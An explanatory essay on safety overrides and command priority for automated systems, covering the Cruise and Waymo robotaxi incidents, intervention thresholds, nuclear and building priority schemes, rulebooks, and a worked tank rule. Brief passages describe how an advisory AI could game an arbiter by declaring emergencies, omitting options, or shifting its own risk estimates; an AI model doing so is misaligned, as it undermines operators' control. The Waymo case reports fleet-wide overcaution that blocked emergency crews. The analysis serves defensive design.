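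The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so even the wrong choice should have left it where it was. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position as a stopping place.

A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The dragging ended only because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault and stopped the car. Otherwise the taxi might have dragged her as far as 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

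Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the first impact. Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, disagrees, pointing to Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as the woman landed in the lane, would have been early enough. They agree about the second movement. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

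Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the post-collision manoeuvre as a way to "minimize safety risks and other disruption". These two aims favour different actions. Pulling over keeps the car from blocking traffic and protects any passengers from a second crash, while standing still protects anyone who may be under the car. This taxi had no passengers, so moving it mainly benefited other traffic.

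The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the risk need not be minimal. Koopman also suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have led the designers to favour moving. This is a guess, but robotaxis had been stranded before. *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that a bug once stopped about a dozen Cruise cars in one intersection and blocked traffic for hours.

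Koopman proposes that the car wait briefly for remote help before moving. In this case, remote staff had the car's video and audio within five seconds, while it was still dragging the woman. If the car had waited a few seconds longer, one of them might have had time to tell it to stay put. Cruise recalled all 950 copies of the software and reported that the taxi would have remained stationary with the update. Cruise had ceased business by the time US regulators closed their investigation in January 2025, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

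### The Waymo blackout

Two years after the Cruise crash, Waymo's driverless taxis caused trouble in the same city by standing still. On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic signals out of action. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a car also sends a request to a remote worker and waits for confirmation that it can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, with a "concentrated spike" in these requests.

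In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that the first signals failed at about noon but that there were no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at intersections until a worker reached them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. The total overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes stops in ordinary congestion.

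The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, against six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. At the electrical substation where the outage began, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. The firefighters had been sent there at 2.18 pm, well before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't explain every obstruction.

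SFMTA warns that its staff don't keep records for this purpose, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. Emergency calls rose by about 40 per cent, and most were unrelated to driverless cars. The evidence that stopped cars delayed particular crews is strong, but nobody has measured how much worse the cars made the evening as a whole.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts suspected a loss of mobile service had cut the cars off from remote help. Waymo's later accounts describe a backlog instead. That fits Koopman's view, quoted by Fortune (2025), that the cause was an "operational management failure" rather than faulty software in the cars.

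A modest rise in demand can turn a delay of seconds into one of minutes if it pushes requests past what remote workers can handle. Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds to deal with a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. Cars rarely wait long at 15 requests a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a worker.

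Poor handling of the queue can make this worse, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so workers may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult with a system that treats every car as independent.

### A false picture and a multiplied precaution

The Cruise taxi moved because its software wrongly classified the collision as a minor side impact. Pulling over is sensible after such an impact, and the same rules would have selected an emergency stop if the software had placed the woman in front of the car. Similarly, on Qantas flight 72, a well-designed protection acted on false sensor data. Better sensing could have prevented the taxi from moving, and so could a rule that kept it still whenever a person's position was uncertain.

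Waymo's software mostly interpreted the situation correctly, since it recognised that the signals were dark. The harm came from hundreds of cars taking the same precaution at the same time. For a single car, a minute's wait is only a short delay, and its own sensors could not detect that the wait had become dangerous to somebody else. Only a count of waiting cars across the whole fleet could reveal the danger. Engineers would also have missed the problem if they had tested one car at one dark signal, however many times they repeated the test.

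Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of these requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, the company and the city agreed that they relied too much on first responders to remove stopped cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a Waymo manager also told the hearing that the company can increase remote help as demand rises.

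Some of these remedies are specific to power cuts, but fleets can get stuck for other reasons. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Stopping at deep water is probably right for each car, but several stopped cars can block traffic, so the fleet needs its own rule.

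The same thing could happen at a chemical plant. One tank can close its inlet without trouble, but if 50 tanks on one supply line close theirs at the same time because they run the same software, the pressure surge might burst the pipe.

### A threshold for intervening

To intervene is to override a command, for instance by stopping the pump when the AI recommends filling. Let *d* be the probability that the command is dangerous, *c* the harm of a needless intervention, and *h* the harm of failing to intervene when the danger is real. Intervening has an expected harm of (1 − *d*) × *c*, because it does harm only if there was no danger. Holding back has an expected harm of *d* × *h*. Intervening is therefore better whenever

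*d* × *h* > (1 − *d*) × *c*, which is the same as *d* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

This is the earlier inequality for the tank, restated for the probability of danger instead of the probability that filling is safe. It gives these thresholds for different proportions of harm:

| Relative harm | Intervene when the probability of danger exceeds | Needless interventions for each justified one, at the threshold |
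|---|---|---|
| *h* = 100*c* | about 1% | 100 |
| *c* = *h*/4 | 20% | 4 |
| *c* = *h* | 50% | 1 |
| *c* = 4*h* | 80% | 0.25 |

A rule with a 1 per cent threshold can be correct even if most of its interventions turn out to be unnecessary. Managers should explain this to staff beforehand, because people who see 100 false interventions for each real one will be tempted to disconnect the equipment.

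The formula assumes that an intervention always works and causes no loss when the danger is real. If stopping causes a loss of *c* whether or not the danger is real, the threshold becomes *c*/*h*, which is still 1 per cent in the first row but 25 per cent in the second. If instead an intervention prevents the harm only half the time, *h* is halved in the original formula, and the two thresholds rise to about 2 and 33 per cent.

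The probability should also be the one that applies when the car makes its decision. Cruise estimated that a collision of the relevant kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. That estimate is averaged over all driving, but the taxi had to choose between moving and staying only after it had hit something. Its choice should depend on the probability that a person is under or against a car that has just struck an object it can't identify. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay still whenever that probability exceeds 0.1 per cent. After a collision with an unidentified object on a city street, the probability will nearly always be higher than that.

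In the blackout, *c* changed during the day. If a crash at a dark signal is 100 times as bad as one car's short wait, a car should wait for confirmation whenever the probability of danger is above 1 per cent. If the queue lengthens until each extra wait does a quarter as much harm as a crash, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. A car facing a 5 per cent risk should therefore wait when it is alone and proceed when 150 others are waiting.

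The formula compares only two actions, so it does not show that Waymo's cars should have taken 5 per cent risks. Another action may be better than both. Waymo could have kept cars out of the dark district or parked them at the kerb while traffic was still moving. It had about five hours between the first signal failures and the surge in requests.

### When the harms are unknown or fall on different people

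The threshold depends only on the ratio of *h* to *c*, so nobody needs an exact value for either. If engineers agree only that an overflow is between 20 and 500 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold lies between 0.2 and 4.8 per cent. If the probability of danger is 10 per cent, the operator should stop the pump whatever the exact ratio. If it is 1 per cent, the estimate of the ratio is too rough to settle the choice. It is then usually best to take the action that is easier to undo while someone finds out more. Here that means stopping the pump, because the operator can restart it later but can't reverse a spill.

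Choosing the action whose mistake can be reversed doesn't work when both mistakes are irreversible. Cutting a ventilator's pressure may deprive a patient of oxygen, and leaving it high may tear a lung. If nobody can say which is worse, designers can't rely on a fixed rule and should look for an action that limits both harms, such as a moderate pressure with a clinician at the bedside.

The formula also adds up harms as though one person bore them all. A company that counts only the harm to itself will get the wrong threshold, and the direction of the error depends on who is left out. At the tank, the owner pays for lost production while the neighbours breathe the vapour, so an owner who ignores them makes *h* too small and stops the pump too rarely. In the blackout, *c* included the harm from delaying the ambulance. Suppose a crash does 16 units of harm, and a wait does one unit to the taxi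 company and three to everyone else. The threshold should be 4/20, or 20 per cent, but the company's own would be 1/17, or about 6 per cent, and its cars would wait for confirmation far too often.

Outsiders can correct such figures only if they have data. SFMTA asked the regulator to make companies consult local agencies on their emergency plans, test the plans with those agencies, and disclose the number, length and location of stoppages. Waymo had volunteered its totals for the day but claimed confidentiality for its detailed reports, so the city could not work out how many stops were near a fire station or on a bus route. The ambulance delay alone is a good reason to disagree with Waymo's argument, made in the same proceeding, that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator to address there.

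A trade-off may be unfair even when the harms on each side are added up correctly. The patient waiting for the ambulance never chose to ride in a driverless taxi, and may reasonably object to bearing a risk so that its passengers can avoid one. One response is to set limits on certain harms instead of counting them in the total, for example by forbidding any car to block an emergency vehicle for more than two minutes.

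### A fixed default or a fresh judgement

Once rule-writers have settled what "safer" means, they can make one cautious action the fixed default or have the system weigh the risks each time. One advantage of a fixed default is speed. The Cruise taxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, too soon for a person to weigh the risks. Engineers can also test a fixed default thoroughly, and people nearby can learn it. A firefighter who knows that a car always stays put after a collision can reach under it with more confidence. A fixed default also doesn't rely on a probability supplied by the system whose advice is in dispute.

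The objection to defaults is that each one is based on how somebody once weighed the risks, and it stays in place after conditions have changed. Waymo's checks worked for a small fleet but failed once the fleet was large. Any single default for the feedwater valve would be wrong in some accidents.

Weighing the risks each time avoids that rigidity. A system that considers the queue for remote help, or an ambulance behind the car, will sometimes find a better action than any default. But the Cruise software adapted its response to the circumstances and still chose badly, because its estimate of where the impact had happened was wrong. A more elaborate calculation using the same estimate would have failed too.

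Weighing the risks would have kept the taxi still if its software had allowed for doubt about the impact, since even a 10 per cent chance of a person in front of the wheels would have been enough. But the software would have had to account for its own uncertainty when its sensors failed, and it had lost track of the woman altogether.

When a decision must be made within seconds, it is better for people to weigh the options in advance and write a short list of circumstances, each with a default action and a verified measurement that triggers it. For example, a driverless car that has hit something that might be a person would stay still until a remote worker has looked at the scene. If there are more requests for help than the remote workers can handle, the company would stop sending cars into the area and park those already there. When people have hours to decide something, such as whether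 to keep a water network running on a doubtful sensor, they can weigh the options at the time.

The tank's list of rules could be short. If the level passes 9.3 metres, the inlet closes over 30 seconds. If the pressure in the supply pipe is already near its limit, the flow goes to the second tank before anything closes. If nobody can verify the level, the tank is treated as full. If several tanks on the line need to close at once, the supply pump slows first.

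## Putting the rules in order

The tank's four rules can apply at the same time. If the supply pipe is near its pressure limit while several tanks on the line are nearly full, one rule requires sending the flow to the second tank first, and another requires slowing the supply pump first. The plant therefore needs to rank the rules and include the AI's recommendations in that ranking.

### Safe-state commands in nuclear plants

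A valve or pump in a nuclear plant may receive commands from several systems at once. A priority module passes on only the command with the highest rank. In its 2009 guidance, ISG-04, the NRC reserves that rank for safety-system commands that put equipment in a safe state. However, other commands may override a safety-system command that only cancels a safe-state command, which helps when a software fault makes the safety system work against itself.

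An advisory AI would be in the same position as a nonsafety station, the NRC's term for an ordinary control screen outside the safety systems. Such a station may operate safety equipment, but only through the priority module and never while the equipment is performing its safety function. It may not suppress a safety function, and it may bypass one only if the affected safety system has determined that the bypass is acceptable.

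The NRC allows an outside station to reset a safety command only after the safety system has determined that its function is complete, and only if the applicant shows that the system has all the information it needs to determine this. If the reset requires an operator's judgement, it may not come from outside, because nothing would prevent an accidental or inappropriate one. At the tank, an outside request to restart the pump would fail until the level system had established that the tank had room again.

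The NRC also expects designers to test a priority module with every possible combination of inputs. A module with ten on-off inputs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If its response also depends on earlier inputs, designers should test every sequence too, and there are about a million two-step sequences. Applicants who leave out any combinations or sequences have to justify it. Only a very simple device can pass such a test, which is a good reason to keep the AI out of the module.

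ISG-04 is no longer the current text because the NRC incorporated it into Regulatory Guide 1.152 in July 2023, according to the agency's *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*. The NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), which announced the change, says the new guide endorses, with some exceptions, a 2016 standard from the engineering institute IEEE. In its draft for comment that spring, the NRC relied on the standard's clause 5.5.4 to rank commands, and asked applicants to analyse any new hazards from connecting safety devices to ordinary ones. A designer should therefore take the ranking from the IEEE clause and read ISG-04 for the reasoning. The new guide describes one acceptable method, and plants may use others. More changes may follow, since the NRC (2025) has proposed adopting the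 2018 edition of IEEE's broader standard for nuclear safety systems.

### Sixteen levels in a building

Many buildings control their fans, pumps and dampers through BACnet, a communication standard that ranks commands by level, whatever they tell the equipment to do. *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays*, a help text for building-management software, lists 16 levels:

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
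| 1 | Manual Life Safety |
| 2 | Automatic Life Safety |
| 5 | Critical Equipment Control |
| 6 | Minimum On/Off |
| 8 | Manual Operator |
| 3, 4, 7 and 9 to 16 | Available |

Each controllable value, such as the speed of a fan, has 16 slots. A command stays in its slot until it is released, and the occupied slot with the highest priority controls the equipment. Suppose an AI that saves energy sets a fan to slow in slot 12. When smoke appears, the fire panel sets it to full speed in slot 2. A firefighter who sees that the fan is feeding the fire can stop it in slot 1. When the firefighter and the panel both release their commands, the fan returns to slow, because the AI's command is still in its slot, however old it is.

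The same persistence can block the AI's commands. If an operator sets the fan by hand at level 8 and forgets to release it, the AI's commands at level 12 have no effect, possibly for months. A plant that copies this scheme should therefore give every command an expiry time.

The list does not define a safe state. A command at level 5 overrides one at level 12 whether it starts the fan or stops it. That suits smoke control, where either action may be right, but it makes the choice of level critical. An installer who puts an AI at level 5, perhaps because it manages important equipment, ranks it above the human operator at level 8.

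### Why Auto GCAS puts the ground last

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to fly into the ground, rolls its wings level and pulls up. Its designers ranked aims instead of commands. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which accompanies an effort to build open-source versions, lists "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and avoiding the ground third. This order looks backwards, because avoiding the ground is the system's sole purpose.

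The order works because the first two aims determine when the system should hold back. If the system can't verify the aircraft's orientation, it switches itself off, since a pull-up based on a false orientation could steer the aircraft into the ground. If no collision is imminent, it does not intervene. When the sensors pass their checks and a crash is close, the system acts. These accidents typically involve a working aircraft whose pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious, so the sensors usually work when the system has to step in.

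Interference also causes deaths indirectly, because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, and needless pull-ups can distract or disorient them. Flying a working aircraft into the ground had been the leading cause of fatal military accidents, but the F-16 had gone more than eight years without such an accident when the FAA VAIL Project described its record. The project also reports many documented saves by the F-16's version of the system. This is strong evidence that ranking ground avoidance last did not make the system too reluctant to intervene.

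Taken literally, though, "do no harm" would forbid every pull-up, because every manoeuvre carries some risk. A system that never acted would fully satisfy both higher-priority aims. The designers avoided this problem by turning each aim into a yes-or-no test, such as whether a collision is imminent.

They also had to decide whether pilots could override the pull-up. Pilots insisted on final authority, and the early test team let them override it at any time. But Mark Skoog, who took part in the tests and is quoted by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, said that even a slight push in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum height, and that in hard pull-ups an override of 0.3 seconds lost the aircraft hundreds of feet. The team therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw, so that a half-conscious nudge would not override the pull-up. The pilot can still pull up harder,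 within the aircraft's angle-of-attack limits, and can always deliberately switch the system off with a paddle on the stick or a push of 19 pounds.

### Strict order and rulebooks

To check a ranking, engineers need an exact definition. Number the rules from 1, the most important, to *L*, and let *Vᵢ*(*x*) be the amount by which option *x* violates rule *i*. Under a strict priority order, *x* beats *y* if there is a rule *k* for which

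*Vₖ*(*x*) < *Vₖ*(*y*), and *Vᵢ*(*x*) = *Vᵢ*(*y*) for every *i* < *k*.

The choice between the two options depends only on the most important rule on which they differ. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible version developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it. A speed limit rule could measure the time spent above the limit, and an injury rule could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Because every outcome has a score, the car can choose the least bad outcome even when it can't avoid a collision.

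A rulebook may leave some pairs of rules unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule it violates less. Suppose a car can either pass too close to an obstacle or cross the lane boundary to avoid doing so. If nobody has ranked clearance against lane keeping, neither path is better, and the developers have to rank the two rules before the car drives. Once every pair is ranked, the rulebook is a strict priority order.

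In one of nuTonomy's experiments, changing how collisions were ranked changed which collision the car planned to have. The researchers gave the planner false input that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car planned to swerve into the other lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit more slowly. When the researchers ranked collisions that would be the car's fault above other collisions, it planned to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road. This would mean a faster impact in exchange for a better legal position. Censi and colleagues argue that such priorities should be set by national or global regulation after public debate, not by engineers.

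Their production rulebook had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen groups. They proved that adding a rule at the very bottom preserves every strict preference already in place. A rule added higher up may overturn decisions engineers have already reviewed. They also rank rules learned from data below the safety rules, and claim that even malicious data then can't compromise safety. That holds only if the safety scores are right, and they would be wrong if the car had a false picture of its situation, as the Cruise taxi did.

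*ScenicRules* (2026), a set of tests for self-driving cars, ranks groups of rules and lets their order change with the situation. An ambulance on duty, for example, may put progress above road rules and drive against the traffic. An algorithm can also swap groups until the order better matches people's judgements of sample drives. Changing the order for a situation needs verified evidence of that situation, because an AI that could declare an emergency by itself could reorder the rules to favour its own recommendation.

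### How a weighted sum differs

A computer can apply strict order step by step. It finds the options that violate rule 1 least, discards the rest, does the same for rule 2, and finally picks the survivor that performs best. With *L* rules, that takes *L* + 1 calculations for each decision, which is slow for a vehicle that replans up to 100 times a second. Engineers therefore often use a single total,

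*J*(*x*) + *w*₁*V*₁(*x*) + … + *w_L* *V_L*(*x*),

where *J* is an ordinary cost such as delay and each weight *w* shows how much a violation counts. The lowest total wins.

Suppose one option has a risk of 2 and a delay of 5 minutes, and another has a risk of 1 and a delay of 60 minutes. If risk strictly comes before delay, the second option is better. If we instead multiply risk by 50, add the delay and choose the lower total, the totals are 105 and 110, so the first wins. With a weight of 100, they are 205 and 160, so the second wins, but the first would win again if the second's delay were 110 minutes. With any fixed weight, a large enough difference in delay can outweigh a difference in risk.

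No cleverer formula solves this in general. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) note in *Lexicographic Descent* that no single number can represent a strict order on two continuous quantities. To see why, suppose a formula gave every combination of risk and delay a number. At each level of risk, delays of 10 and 20 minutes would get different numbers, leaving a gap between them. Strict order puts everything at one risk level ahead of everything at a higher one, so the gaps for different risk levels could not overlap. Each gap would then contain its own fraction, which is impossible because a continuous scale has more levels of risk than there are fractions.

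Weights do work if violations come in whole steps. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) scores each rule only as satisfied or not, and multiplies the score by a constant that grows exponentially with the rule's priority. With a base of 2.01, three rules get weights of about 2.01, 4.04 and 8.12, so the top rule outweighs the other two together, which total 6.05. On its own, however, this kind of score is the same for an overfill of one centimetre as for an overfill of one metre.

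Besides being slow, working through the rules one at a time can lead a planner to settle on a path that leaves no good options for the other rules, because it considers only rule 1 at first. Penlington and colleagues keep all the rules in the total and gradually shrink the weights of the lower ones, so these still affect the early search. Their method did better than the step-by-step approach in a driving case study. Its general guarantee covers only the top rule, and even for that rule the method may stop at a point where small changes no longer help but a large one would.

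The usual choice of weights is also unreliable. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, examined the common ratio of 100 to 10 to 1 for safety, law and comfort, and tested their methods in simulation. In nine of eleven types of traffic scenario, the weights they calibrated to reproduce the strict order were nearly equal. Where the data constrained the weights, comfort needed at least about 89, but the usual ratio gave it 10. Each weight has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking its rule, and a large ratio between the weights doesn't ensure that. No set of weights stayed valid throughout a simulated drive, and a set typically failed by the next sample.

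The shape of the penalty also matters. Suppose each centimetre of liquid above the tank's limit is worth one unit of profit. If the penalty is *w* units per centimetre, any *w* above 1 keeps the level at the limit. If the penalty is *w* times the square of the overfill, the most profitable overfill is 1/(2*w*) centimetres, which is half a centimetre when *w* is 1 and 0.005 when *w* is 100, but never zero. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove more generally that when breaking a rule brings a gain like this one, no finite weight on a squared penalty reproduces the strict order exactly.

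They suggest using weights with a monitor that switches to the step-by-step method when the weights fail, although their monitor caught only some of the failures. The tank's arbiter can apply the strict order directly, without weights, because it has only a few actions to compare and minutes to compare them.

### Tolerances that run in a circle

Strict order also has a serious flaw. If one action has a risk of 1.000 and another a risk of 1.001, the arbiter chooses the first even if it takes ten hours longer. Nobody can estimate risk that precisely, so the arbiter would be accepting the delay for a difference that may not exist.

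The obvious fix is to allow a tolerance when comparing risks. Suppose engineers measure risk in expected injuries per million operations and treat two risks as equal if they differ by no more than 0.5. When two options are equally risky by this measure, the engineers choose the one with the shorter delay.

| Option | Risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 30 minutes |
| B | 1.4 | 20 minutes |
| C | 1.8 | 10 minutes |

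A and B differ by 0.4, which is within the tolerance, so B beats A on speed. B and C also differ by 0.4, so C beats B on speed. But A and C differ by 0.8, which exceeds the tolerance, so A beats C on safety, and every option loses to another.

An arbiter that compares the options in pairs will still produce an answer, but the answer will depend on the order of the list. Starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. An arbiter that repeats the comparison every second might switch between the three options indefinitely.

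The circle comes from combining the tolerance with a tie-break on delay. Mathematicians call a preference that counts only differences above a threshold a semiorder, and *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) says semiorders originated in the social sciences as a model of preference. On risk alone, A beats C and B ties with both, which is consistent. Breaking those ties by delay can create a circle because B ties with both A and C even though A and C don't tie with each other.

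Fixed bands remove the circle. Let one band run from 1.0 up to but not including 1.5, and the next from 1.5 up to 2.0. A and B are now in the same band, so B wins on delay, and both beat C. No circle can form because an option's band and delay don't depend on the other options, and the arbiter applies strict order to those two values.

Bands cause problems at their edges. Risks of 1.00 and 1.49 count as equal, but 1.49 is preferred to 1.51 whatever the delay, so the original flaw remains wherever two options fall on either side of an edge. If an estimate fluctuates around 1.5, the decision could also keep switching. Engineers can reduce these problems by placing edges where something physical changes, such as the pressure at which a relief valve opens. They should also determine the band from verified measurements, because if an AI estimates its own risk, a small error could move the estimate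 from 1.51 to 1.49 and into the lower band.

Another fix is to keep every option within 0.5 of the safest one and then choose the fastest. Here that rule keeps A and B, selects B, and avoids the circle. But if A is missing from the list, B becomes the safest option, C is within 0.5 of it, and the rule selects C. An AI that draws up the list could therefore get C chosen over B by leaving out A. With fixed bands, B beats C whether or not A is listed, so bands are the better choice when the AI proposes the options.

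### Authority in one direction

The AI can still influence a limit if it may only tighten it. If the tank's pump stops at 9.3 metres and the AI proposes a stopping level *a*, the arbiter uses the smaller of 9.3 and *a*, so a proposal of 8.5 takes effect and one of 9.7 does nothing. The worst the AI can do this way is stop the pump too early, so the plant can use the AI's warnings without first proving that they are reliable.

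Engineers build the same arrangement into hardware. Lang's patent *Apparatus and method for prioritization of multiple commands*, assigned to Westinghouse, describes a ventilation damper in a reactor's containment building. A temperature controller normally opens and closes the damper. A second controller monitors the pressure in the building and has priority, but it can only command the damper to close. While the pressure is normal, it sends no command, and the temperature controller continues to operate the damper. A pilot flying with Auto GCAS has a similar power in pitch and can add to the system's pull-up.

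One-way authority, which lets an AI tighten limits but not relax them, fails where extra caution does harm. Suppose a water main bursts above 6 bar, and the top floor of a hospital loses its supply below 3. An AI guarding only against bursts could lower the ceiling to 2.5 bar and cut off the top floor without relaxing any limit. The reactor's feedwater valve sometimes has to be open and sometimes closed, so neither direction counts as tightening.

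The usual answer is to limit how far the AI can tighten. At the tank, the plant could set a minimum of 8 metres, so that the stopping level becomes

max(8.0, min(9.3, *a*)).

A proposal of 5 metres would then result in 8 metres. The permission also needs a time limit. Otherwise each cautious change lowers the level a little and nothing raises it again, until the tank is too empty to be useful. Even with both safeguards, a faulty AI that supervises 50 tanks could tighten all of them at once, so the plant should limit how many tanks the AI can change in an hour.

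### A rule for the tank

A ranking also has to cover ties and missing commands. Lang's patent handles both for two controllers of equal rank. If one sends no command, or sends "on" and "off" together, the arbiter follows the other. If neither sends a usable command, the arbiter sends nothing and the equipment stays as it is. If they send clear but opposite commands, the arbiter moves the equipment to its safe state and can also enable manual control. In one example, a valve's safe state is open because that keeps an emergency pump from damaging itself.

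Letting a tank keep filling would be dangerous, so silence should lead to a different action in that case. A complete rule might read as follows.

1. The level is the highest reading that has passed its checks within the last minute. As an exception, while a worker stands at the sight glass and reports the level every minute, that report replaces the sensors.
2. Without a verified level, the tank counts as full. Without a verified pressure, the supply pipe counts as near its limit. Without a verified level in the second tank, that tank also counts as full.
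3. At 9.3 metres, filling stops, whatever the AI recommends.
4. The first of these lines that fits determines how it stops:
   - If someone is working on the supply pipe, or another tank on the line is closing, the supply pump slows to a halt over two minutes and then the inlet closes.
   - If the pipe is near its pressure limit and the second tank has room, the flow moves there within two minutes and then the inlet closes.
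   - If the pipe is near its pressure limit and the second tank is full, the pump slows to a halt over two minutes and then the inlet closes.
   - In all other cases, the inlet closes over 30 seconds.
5. The AI may lower the stopping level to as little as 8 metres. It may not raise the level above 9.3 metres or restart filling. Its change expires after two hours unless an operator renews it, and an operator can cancel it sooner.
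6. If two commands of equal rank conflict, the one that lets less liquid into the tank wins, an alarm sounds, and the operator gets manual control within these limits.
7. A stop ends when the verified level has been at least 30 centimetres below the stopping level for ten minutes and an operator restarts filling. If a stop lasts an hour, the supervisor decides whether to flush the supply pipe.

In the original case, the sensors read 9.2 and 9.3 metres. The arbiter uses the higher reading and closes the inlet over 30 seconds, and the AI's estimate of 6 metres has no effect. Even the slowest kind of stop keeps the level within the 9.5-metre limit. The reading may be a minute old, which could add as much as 5 centimetres, and the pump may take two minutes to stop, which could add another 10. The level then reaches 9.45 metres at most, so the sensors can read up to 5 centimetres too low without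 the tank exceeding the limit.

If foam has caused both sensors to give false readings, the rule causes a false intervention. A worker can then check the sight glass and report 6 metres, and an operator can restart filling ten minutes later. Equipment that can't stop for ten minutes would need a different rule, especially a different second clause.

The seventh clause follows the NRC's logic for resets, since the level system must show that there is room before anyone can restart the pump. It also requires an operator because an empty tank doesn't prove that the cause of the problem is gone. The last sentence is there because stopping the pump is harmful if the liquid hardens in the pipe.

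### Finding contradictions and gaps

A rule's faults tend to appear only when several unusual conditions coincide, so reading it carefully is a poor way to find them. Engineers can instead check the rule with a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions or proves that there are none. They translate the rule into logic and use the solver to search for a situation in which the rule fails. The solver either finds one, which the engineers can study, or proves that no possible input makes it fail.

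The earlier list of four short rules for the tank fails such a check. A solver searching for a situation with no permitted action could return a level of 9.3 metres, a supply pipe near its limit and a full second tank. The list requires the inlet to close, but only after the flow has moved to the second tank, which has no room. A search for two conflicting instructions could return the case at the start of this section, with a pipe near its limit and several tanks closing. The fourth clause of the longer rule resolves both cases.

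Clauses that are far apart can also contradict each other. Suppose the seventh clause had allowed a restart at any level below 9.0 metres. If the AI had lowered the stopping level to 8.5 metres, an operator could restart the pump at 8.7 metres and the arbiter would immediately stop it again. Tying the restart to the current stopping level removes that conflict.

When only the first matching rule applies, two rules can never both take effect, but an earlier rule may still override a later safeguard. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a study of medical rules for AI systems, gives an example in which a safety rule blocks a drug for a patient on blood thinners, but a higher-priority rule allows it again. Engineers should therefore check the outcomes the rules produce together as well as each rule on its own. For the tank, they would look for any situation in which filling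 continues when the level is at or above 9.3 metres.

Some checks compare two situations. In the medical study, a patient's urgency must never fall because a critical fact has become unknown. For the tank, the solver would look for a case where replacing a verified level with "unknown" lets the pump keep running. It could also look for two cases that differ only in the AI's recommendation, where the recommendation keeps the pump running past 9.3 metres.

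The study used a solver called Z3 to check 832 invented sets of medical rules, of which 612 contained a violation. The solver found all 612 with no false alarms, taking about three milliseconds per set. Testing each set with 1,000 random inputs or sequences of events found 569 and missed the other 43. Random testing found only 56.5 per cent of the violations that required six conditions to coincide, and 35.7 per cent of those that required twelve. Three physicians reviewed a sample of 30 sets and, by majority vote, found 16 of its 20 violations.

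A leading AI model also found all 612, although it took about 5.9 seconds per set. It could be useful as a second check, but unlike the solver, it does not prove that a rule is safe. A smaller open model made 17 errors, including six in which it passed a dangerous rule as safe.

The researchers also encoded three published medical guidelines. Under one, doctors should treat severe high blood pressure in pregnancy urgently if either of two readings is too high. When the researchers deliberately replaced "or" with "and", the solver generated a hypothetical patient with one dangerous reading who would have gone untreated. The same error in the tank's fourth clause would allow a quick closure while a crew was working on the pipe.

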